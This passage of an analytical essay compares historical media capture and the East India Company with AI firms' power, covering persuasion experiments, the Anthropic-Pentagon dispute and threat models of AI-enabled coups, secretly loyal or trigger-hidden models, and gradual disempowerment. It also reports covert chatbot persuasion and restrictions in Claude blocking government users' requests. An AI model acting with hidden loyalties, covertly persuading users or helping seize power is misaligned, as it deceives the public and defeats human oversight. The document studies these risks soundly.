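An official finding against a firm deters it only if customers, voters and other officials hear about it. Judges, legislators and inspectors also depend on news outlets, because they often need publicity before anyone acts on what they uncover. Media capture is control of news outlets, by payment, ownership or pressure, that keeps damaging information from the public. The best evidence on what it costs comes from Peru, where the man who bribed the country's judges, legislators and television channels kept records of the payments.

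### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He made the people he bribed sign receipts and sometimes contracts, and he had many of the meetings filmed. He could use the recordings to threaten anyone who might turn on him, including the president. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the receipts, videos and later testimony to work out the size of the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

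| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | $250,000 for all judges |
| Members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had receipts for only some of them, assumed the payments were monthly, and estimated what 26 others received. Even if the total is far off, television still cost far more than the courts.

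For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. It also promised to broadcast nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval.

### Why television cost the most

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, since Montesinos paid the most to remove it. But channel owners were also much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them. The owners also had leverage because Montesinos needed all of the main channels.

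Montesinos had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could broadcast what the others were hiding. In Congress and the Supreme Court, he needed only a majority. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority, so Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members and ignore anyone who asked for too much. He paid twelve to change parties and five more to stay in their parties as informants. In the Supreme Court, three of the five judges were enough to decide a case.

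The size of the bribes therefore reflected how hard each check was to replace as well as how much it mattered. Judges were cheap to bribe, but Montesinos needed them to control television. In 1997 Channel 2, still independent, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. The government stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning television channels. A friendly judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

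The bribed television channels protected the corrupt judges in turn, because honest judges had almost nowhere to expose them. The channels also weakened the opposition. They ignored a press conference by one of Fujimori's rivals for the presidency, and Montesinos then remarked that "it never existed", although Channel N, a small cable channel he had not bribed, had shown it.

McMillan and Zoido also think television mattered because it helps citizens act together. Protesting alone is dangerous and useless, so people protest when they expect many others to join them. To expect that, they have to know about an abuse and know that everyone else knows too. A broadcast to millions gives them this knowledge, whereas a newspaper with a small readership doesn't.

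### How one small channel helped end the scheme

Montesinos may have thought Channel N too small to matter, since it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. It also belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898, and the owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell.

On 14 September 2000, the congressman Fernando Olivera held a press conference and played a leaked video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to switch to Fujimori's side. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him. But Channel N showed the video repeatedly, and the bribed channels soon broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people had already heard about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan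 and resigned by fax.

Channel N could broadcast the tape only because somebody took it from Montesinos's collection and Olivera was brave enough to show it. Independent newspapers had criticized the government for years without bringing it down, so the proof on the tape probably mattered as much as the channel.

### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this kind of bargaining. In the model, a politician has done something wrong and *n* news outlets have proof. Each outlet can publish the story or accept a payment to keep quiet.

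The politician has to offer every outlet at least *a*, the amount it would earn as the sole publisher, because an outlet that publishes while all the others keep quiet has the story to itself. This is more than each outlet would earn if they all published and shared the audience. Secret payments and political favours are wasteful, so giving an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit costs the politician τ dollars. Silencing all *n* outlets therefore costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the politician does it only if staying in office is worth more than that.

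Each outlet's chance to be the only one that publishes protects the public, because a politician who wants silence must give every outlet the full value of an exclusive. Suppose an exclusive is worth $10 million, giving an outlet $1 of benefit costs the politician $2, and staying in office is worth $100 million to the politician. Silencing three outlets costs 3 × 2 × $10 million, or $60 million, so the politician pays. Silencing ten would cost $200 million, so the politician gives up and the story comes out. If the outlets accepted only their shares of the lost revenue, silence would cost $20 million in both cases.

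This works only if the outlets are independent of each other. If three companies owned all ten, the politician would need to pay only three owners, and the price would presumably fall back towards $60 million.

The model assumes that one outlet's report reaches every voter. Channel N reached very few, so Montesinos could ignore it until it had a story that the other channels felt they had to repeat.

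Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries fits the model. Where state-owned newspapers had a large share of the market, the chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. Countries where a few newspapers dominated the market showed similar differences. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude. Leaders who stay in power longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

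An extension of the model shows why a lack of scandals is hard to interpret. Politicians may be behaving well because the press is effective, or an obedient press may not be reporting their misconduct.

Competition among newspapers does not always protect them from advertisers' influence. *Media Capture in China* (Mei, Strömberg and Wu) found that Chinese firms involved in misconduct bought more newspaper advertising than other firms did, and that newspapers in more competitive local markets were more susceptible to this influence. Those papers may have needed the advertising more, and censorship may have reduced what they could earn from an exclusive story. Having many outlets probably protects the public only if those outlets can afford to lose an advertiser.

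### Advertising as payment in Hungary

Advertising is harder to recognize as a bribe than cash, because governments and companies have ordinary reasons to buy it. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) distinguished favors from ordinary advertising in Hungary by comparing the advertising of state-owned firms, such as the national lottery and utilities, with that of private firms, which presumably wanted to reach customers.

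Until 2015, most media connected to the Hungarian right belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, a former college roommate of Viktor Orbán, the right-wing prime minister. In 2011, the group bought *Metropol*, a free newspaper. Within a month, the newspaper's share of state-owned firms' print advertising rose from 20 to 50 percent, while its share of private firms' advertising stayed low. A change in readership is unlikely to explain such a fast rise.

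The group had also bought several billboard companies in 2009. After the right won the 2010 election, the share of state-owned firms' billboard advertising that went to these companies rose from 30 percent to over 80 percent. Billboards don't carry articles, so a shared preference for conservative journalism can't explain the increase.

After Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015, state-owned firms cut the share of their print advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies from 60 to 20 percent. His main political daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, then began to cover government corruption scandals about as often as its left-wing rival did. The reverse happened at Origo, a leading news website, after a business group with ties to one of Orbán's allies bought it in 2016. State-owned firms advertised there more, and it covered corruption less.

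Szeidl and Szucs estimated that favours of this kind cost the government about $1.90 for each dollar of benefit to a connected outlet. This is their measure of τ in Besley and Prat's model.

The timing is good evidence that advertising and coverage moved together for political reasons. It is harder to tell whether the money changed the coverage or went to owners who already supported the government. In the published version of the study, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) used changes in coverage under the same owner to separate the two explanations, and found that both were important. They also concluded that targeted advertising can change who owns the media, because it makes outlets more profitable for investors who support the government.

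### Why Russian television backed Yeltsin in 1996

Russia's television owners needed less persuading to support the government. Boris Berezovsky controlled ORT, the main national channel, although the state held most of its shares. Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV, the leading private channel, which had criticized President Yeltsin's war in Chechnya. In the 1996 election both channels supported Yeltsin against the Communist Gennady Zyuganov, and NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, worked on Yeltsin's campaign.

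Berezovsky had said that Sibneft's money would pay for this kind of support, so the company was partly a payment in advance. But both owners also had a lot to lose if the Communists won. In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet that keeps quiet loses revenue and wants compensation for it. An owner who shares the politician's interest may accept much less, and then a second or third channel adds little protection if its owner has the same interest.

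Yeltsin won the second round by about 54 percent to 40. Nobody can say how many of those votes he owed to television, because he also had the resources of the state and many Russians feared a return to communism. The election is better evidence that a few owners could coordinate their coverage than that it decided the result.

The owners kept their channels after the election, so when they lost the Svyazinvest auction a year later, they could use the channels against the government. But their power did not last, and by the time Besley and Prat published their study, state-controlled companies owned all of Russia's national broadcasters.

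### How well AI persuades people

Montesinos had to bribe people who could reach the public. AI firms can reach the public directly, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A firm could try to change public opinion about a law through its own chatbot.

Chatbots can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including world champion debaters. In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. The table shows how much further their agreement moved than after a chat about something unrelated.

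| Persuader | Average effect (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the trained debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

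A fourth experiment tested whether people would also donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

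Political campaigns could still find such a tool useful. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give power to the firms that supply the models, because those firms can decide which positions a model will argue for.

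But in all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

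Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A broader measure that combined three questions did detect an effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40 percent never saw it mentioned. The arguments also did little to persuade those who saw them, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a whole conversation. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and were less willing to recommend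 it.

These results make it unlikely that a firm could secretly change many people's minds on one issue just by altering its chatbot's instructions. But a shift of 1 point could decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues did not test a model trained to persuade or one that relied on biased sources. A firm could also push a general political outlook across many subjects instead of arguing about one policy, although outsiders would then have more chances to detect it.

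A clumsy attempt to control information through a chatbot is easy to detect. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users and journalists noticed almost immediately.

### Could AI assistants become gatekeepers?

A firm can also influence people by leaving out information, which none of these experiments tested. Someone who asks an AI assistant for the day's news may never learn that the assistant skipped a story about the firm that made it.

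This matters more as assistants take over tasks that people used to do themselves. In the opinion article *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of 2026. These can act for their users, for example by booking a restaurant. Colville fears that a few firms could end up deciding what people buy and which news they see, and could charge sellers high commissions or favour their own partners. The article gives no figures on how many people rely on these agents, and the harms it describes are predictions.

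Besley and Prat's model suggests that such gateways could weaken the press even if every newspaper stayed independent. Suppose ten newspapers publish a story but most people get their news from three assistants. Anyone trying to suppress the story would have to win over three companies instead of ten, and a firm trying to suppress a story about itself may already own one of the three. Newspapers could also lose readers to the assistants. If that cut the value of an exclusive from $10 million to $5 million, the cost of silencing all ten would fall from $200 million to $100 million.

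Competition limits this danger as long as people can easily switch assistants or go straight to a newspaper. A rival firm would also gain from reporting what another firm's assistant had hidden. The danger grows if an assistant holds years of someone's messages, appointments and preferences, because switching would then be tedious.

Several AI firms also own places where people find news. Google has its search engine, Google News and YouTube, Microsoft has Bing and the news site MSN, and Elon Musk controls both Grok and the social network X. Some AI firms also pay publishers to use their articles. This is ordinary business, but a struggling newspaper that depended on the money might hesitate to investigate the company paying it, as the Hungarian evidence suggests. Cohen's *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* goes further and argues that the biggest technology companies give a few owners personal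 power over information and politics. It bases this on how the companies work and doesn't measure what their owners have done to the news. The experiments and cases above don't show that AI firms have used their ownership of these services to suppress stories about themselves.

An AI firm may also learn a great deal about its users, which it could use to persuade or blackmail them. Velez and colleagues note that existing research finds only modest effects from tailoring political messages to individuals, so blackmail may be the more serious danger. Montesinos tapped the telephones of his allies as well as his enemies, and his agents hid cameras in a brothel to collect material for blackmail. Officials and journalists now ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their unfinished work. A firm that stored these conversations could know far more about the officials who supervise it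 than they know about the firm, though none of the research described here found an AI firm using such conversations against anyone.

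## Can a state control a company it depends on?

Governments find it hard to discipline a firm they depend on. Britain had this problem with the East India Company, which came to rule much of India. Parliament first took some control over the Company's rule in 1773 but did not end that rule until 1858.

### How a trading company came to govern Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It was mainly a trading business until 1757, when its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his men out of the battle. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes from about 20 million people in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

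From 1767 the Company paid the British government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a reason to keep it profitable. Many members of Parliament owned Company stock, and others were former employees who had grown rich in India and bought seats in the House of Commons. Ministers in turn influenced the Company by encouraging their allies to acquire stock and vote with the government at shareholders' meetings.

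These ties made it hard to punish anyone. In 1773 the Commons found that Clive had obtained £234,000 for himself in Bengal, then resolved that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country".

### What Parliament got for its loan

The Company raised its dividend to 12.5 percent in 1771, although its military costs were rising and a famine had just killed a large part of Bengal's population. In June 1772 a banking panic in London cut off its credit. It had huge stocks of unsold tea and could not pay its debts. The Bank of England would not lend enough to cover them, so the directors asked the government for more than £1 million.

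In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million, limited its dividend until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The Act named Warren Hastings governor-general and appointed a council of four to govern Bengal with him. It set up a royal court in Calcutta, banned officials from accepting presents and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India.

Ministers could now read the company's letters but still could not give it orders. Hastings and his council were soon fighting each other, and a letter from London took about six months to reach them. When the Commons called for Hastings's recall in 1782, the directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them and Hastings stayed.

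In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to transfer the Company's powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents warned that the commissioners would control thousands of well-paid jobs in India and could use them to buy political support at home. The Commons passed the bill, but George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

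The next prime minister, William Pitt, had the Company's support, and his India Act of 1784 was more careful. It created a Board of Control, a group of ministers and other royal advisers who could read and change the directors' orders on government, war and taxes. Shareholders could no longer overturn decisions that the Board had approved. The directors kept control of trade and the right to appoint officials.

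This was real control, but distance weakened it. The Act condemned "schemes of conquest" in India, yet the Company's armies conquered far more land after 1784 than before. The Company was not always to blame, since Richard Wellesley, who led much of the expansion, was the government's own choice as governor-general. He could start a war before anyone in London knew about it.

Parliament also tried to punish past abuses. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787 for extortion and misrule. His trial before the Lords began in 1788 and ended with his acquittal in 1795. His defence cost him about £70,000, and the Company gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. The trial may have warned later officials that Parliament could examine their conduct, but a process that took seven years was too slow for routine supervision.

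### Why control took 85 years

Parliament gained most when the Company needed something from it.

| Year | What the Company needed | What Parliament gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A loan | A governor-general and council named by law; access to letters |
| 1784 | More time to pay customs duties | The Board of Control |
| 1793 | A new charter | Some cargo space for private merchants |
| 1813 | A new charter | An end to the monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
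| 1833 | A new charter | An end to all the Company's trade, including trade with China |
| 1853 | A new charter | The right to appoint a third of the directors; competitive exams for officials |

The Company's monopoly would lapse unless Parliament renewed the charter, so delay hurt the Company. This gave Parliament the same advantage that the Polish securities commission had from its power to withdraw licences. Each renewal also brought a parliamentary inquiry and gave rivals a date to prepare for. Merchants from Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports campaigned against the monopoly before the 1813 renewal.

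But Parliament could not credibly threaten to shut the Company down, because nobody else had the officials and soldiers to govern its territory. By the early 1800s the Company's army had about 200,000 men. Many politicians also still had the fear that had defeated Fox's bill, so they preferred to leave appointments in India with the directors rather than give them to the government of the day. From 1793, the best opportunity to change the terms of the Company's charter came only once every twenty years.

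The East India Company's shareholders gave up its trade partly because Parliament's 1833 settlement guaranteed them a generous dividend of 10.5 percent, paid by Indian taxpayers.

Ministers could decide the main lines of the Company's policy after 1784, so it was not out of control for the whole 85 years. Many ministers were content to let the Company do the work. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the Company's Bengal army mutinied or had to be disarmed, and a wider rebellion followed. British forces crushed the rebellion, but it prompted Parliament to transfer the Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. Parliament now had control, though Indians had no vote under either the Company or the Crown.

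### How far governments depend on AI firms

Governments depend on AI firms because officials have built the firms' models into everyday work, especially in the United States. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and the following month the firm agreed to supply all three branches of government. The military also used Claude through contractors, as part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs to sort and analyse intelligence.

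The dependence may be harder to escape in cybersecurity. Once attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, defenders need AI that finds them first. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with this ability, in April 2026. The White House had tried to ban Anthropic's products weeks earlier, but agencies were soon clamouring for the model, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

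### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude, and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control.

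The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders can't base their plans on a vital system if its maker reserves control over how they use it.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label designed to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Using the Act would mean declaring the firm essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a supply chain risk.

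Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers told the firm they were worried about the dispute, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet on 4 March the Defense Department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still emailing Anthropic draft contract terms and wrote that "we are very close here".

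Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws. The results conflict.

| | California district court | Washington, D.C., appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A procurement law on military systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | The department had enough evidence that relying on Claude was a security risk |
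| Effect | Blocks the wider ban on Anthropic | Lets the department keep Claude out of defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott it. The government had already retreated from that order, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

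The appeals court saw the dispute as one over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

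The two courts also seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the firm could not access, change or shut down Claude once it was running on military systems. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both findings can be true, because even if a firm cannot access an installed model, it still decides how to train the next one. The department tests each new model before using it, so its exposure depends on how much those tests can find.

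On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by late November, but Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

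### Who could coerce whom?

Neither side made the other give in. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the department as a customer, and the department got unrestricted models from other firms.

Replacing Claude took a little over seven months. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but stopped using Claude only around the start of October because so many systems contained it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir runs Maven for the department, so it benefits if the switch looks smooth. Michael said soldiers preferred the newer version of ChatGPT.

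The Department of Defense could switch from Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models of similar quality and accepted its terms. Parliament never had a similar choice of companies to govern Bengal. Michael admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

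The government was less consistent about Mythos, an Anthropic model that rivals could not easily match, and both wanted to use it and restricted access to it. White House officials discussed working together on Mythos in April, while the department was defending the supply chain label in court. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model by then. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, but only because the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

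The dispute is good evidence that one American firm could not hold the military to its terms in 2026. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because the department was a customer, and choosing between suppliers is much easier than making them all obey a safety law they dislike. The president also imposed his ban without a new law or a hearing for the firm. A government that can do this to a company for criticizing it has plenty of power, but it could use that power to silence a firm's warnings as easily as to stop its abuses.

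### Could a lead of months become decisive?

The department would lose its advantage if one firm moved far ahead of the others. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a five-step argument that this could happen quickly.

1. The leading firms are now within a few months of each other, and their models are largely interchangeable.
2. At some point AI will do AI research as well as people do, and each generation of models will speed up work on the next.
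3. When progress is that fast, a lead of a few months becomes a huge difference in ability.
4. Rivals' models and human institutions might then be unable to defend anyone against the leader's AI.
5. The leader could sell its AI to the army and police while keeping it loyal to the firm. Or it could keep its best system as an internal model, one that only the firm uses, and develop weapons with it.

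The third step is that the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. If a model's ability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's model is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival's. With a three-month lead, the ratio is about 1.2 if ability doubles every year, 8 if it doubles every month, and 64 if it doubles every half month. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because there is no agreed unit of ability.

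The argument depends heavily on the second step. If AI research speeds up only a little, perhaps because experiments still need scarce chips and take time to run, the leader never gets far ahead. Cotra accepts this and makes the conclusion conditional on how fast progress becomes. The fourth step is uncertain even if progress is fast, because defending a system may be easier than attacking it, and a model eight times as capable by some measure would not necessarily be able to defeat an army.

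### Power without many helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. The East India Company, for example, lost India after its own soldiers mutinied. If AI could do all of these people's work, a small group could seize power without persuading many others to help.

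They describe three ways this could become possible. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey one leader instead of the law. Systems might appear to serve the public while secretly serving someone else, and could pass this loyalty on to the models they help build. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. The first danger comes mainly from heads of state and military leaders, and the second mainly from people inside AI firms.

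Part of the argument rests on how much labour a firm could command. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough computing power for 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The assumption about efficiency may also be wrong.

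All this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. They think such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but they also cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which the median estimate for human-level AI fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, which gives secret loyalty some experimental support, but keeping a goal hidden through years of military testing would be much harder.

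An AI firm with close rivals would find it harder to seize power, because those rivals could supply the state with AI to defend itself. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with a single leading firm, but they don't think competition removes it. If one firm's AI already ran much of an army, the state could not quickly replace it, even with an equally good competitor's.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no coup and perhaps no one with bad intentions. Its premises are that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and that AI could gradually take over these roles. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies and most of its security from machines would have less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies.

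Oil states offer a rough comparison, since governments that live on oil money often tax their people little and ignore them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades. However, Norway still needed its people to do the work and staff the army, so its example doesn't test the full argument.

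### Could the state act first?

An AI firm has weaknesses that software can't remove. Weapons need factories, materials and testing. Data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, and police and soldiers can reach them, so a firm without an army could lose its computers within hours, however good its plans were.

Davidson and colleagues' partial answer is that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out, and that an AI skilled at hacking might take over automated weapons the state had already built. Such a takeover would work only if the state had deployed many of these weapons and secured them badly, and governments, not AI firms, decide how many to deploy and how to secure them.

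A government could also take over the firm before it became too strong. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, considered partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The Anthropic dispute makes this plausible, because the Defense Department threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation over two contract terms. It would presumably go further if it feared for its own survival. Nationalization would end the firm's independence but put the same AI in the hands of a president or a few officials, and Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state as dangerous as company executives.

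The government would also have to act in time. Britain took 85 years to replace the East India Company, whose armies and territory were impossible to hide. If Cotra is right about the speed of AI research, a government might have only months, and the first signs would appear in internal models that few people outside the firm had seen.

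## How do AI firms compare with the bodies that oversee them?

A government can act before a firm grows too strong only if officials can see what the firm is doing and can stop it. In late 2026, American federal officials could not reliably do either. They learned about some dangerous incidents late, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most capable models, although several states and the European Union had. But the AI firms were weaker than one would expect from their wealth, because they had close rivals, needed outside money and got little for their spending on elections.

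### Money, staff and pay

Three public bodies do much of the official testing and supervision of the most capable AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models but can't punish anyone. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

| Organization | Money | Staff and pay | Date of figures |
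|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of $17.0 billion and operating costs of about $17.6 billion in one quarter; possible valuation above $2 trillion | – | July–September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee | September 2026; pay from 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Revenue of about $400 billion a year | – | 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million a year from Congress | Most civil service salaries stop at about $195,000 | 2024; pay from 2025 |
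| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff; salaries up to about £145,000 | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 125 staff | 2025 |

Anthropic published its results because it plans to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported them in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The valuations come from Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), and the figure for OpenAI's pay comes from the Wall Street Journal.

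The figures for the public bodies are older, and their budgets may have grown since, but that would hardly change the comparison. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, about twice the British institute's annual budget. Even if that budget were ten times as large, it would equal about five days of Anthropic's revenue.

A regulator needs less money than the firm it supervises, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But it needs some people who understand the models as well as the firm's engineers do, so the difference in pay matters more. OpenAI's average stock award was more than seven times the highest ordinary salary in the American civil service, though a few very large awards may raise that average. The British institute has still hired a technical staff, so some experts evidently accept much lower pay.

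### Concentration in the supply chain

A firm is harder to control when nobody else can supply what it sells. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory, one firm does close to 90 percent of the work, which alone adds about 8,100 to the score.

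| Layer | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | Close to 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

AI firms depend on suppliers they don't control. An AI firm can lose access to chips if a single supplier fails or a government blocks exports, whereas the Russian oligarchs owned their oil wells. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing the supply altogether, since a higher price for one input would add little to the cost of the final product. Competition authorities can do little to prevent this, because many of the suppliers are abroad or under state control.

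The low score for AI models can understate how much power one firm has. It measures how people spread their use among about a dozen providers, so it would stay low even if one firm had a far better internal model that nobody else could use. The index also treats each layer separately, so it doesn't capture the combined position of a firm like Google, which sells cloud computing, designs its own AI chips and develops leading models.

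### What officials learn, and when

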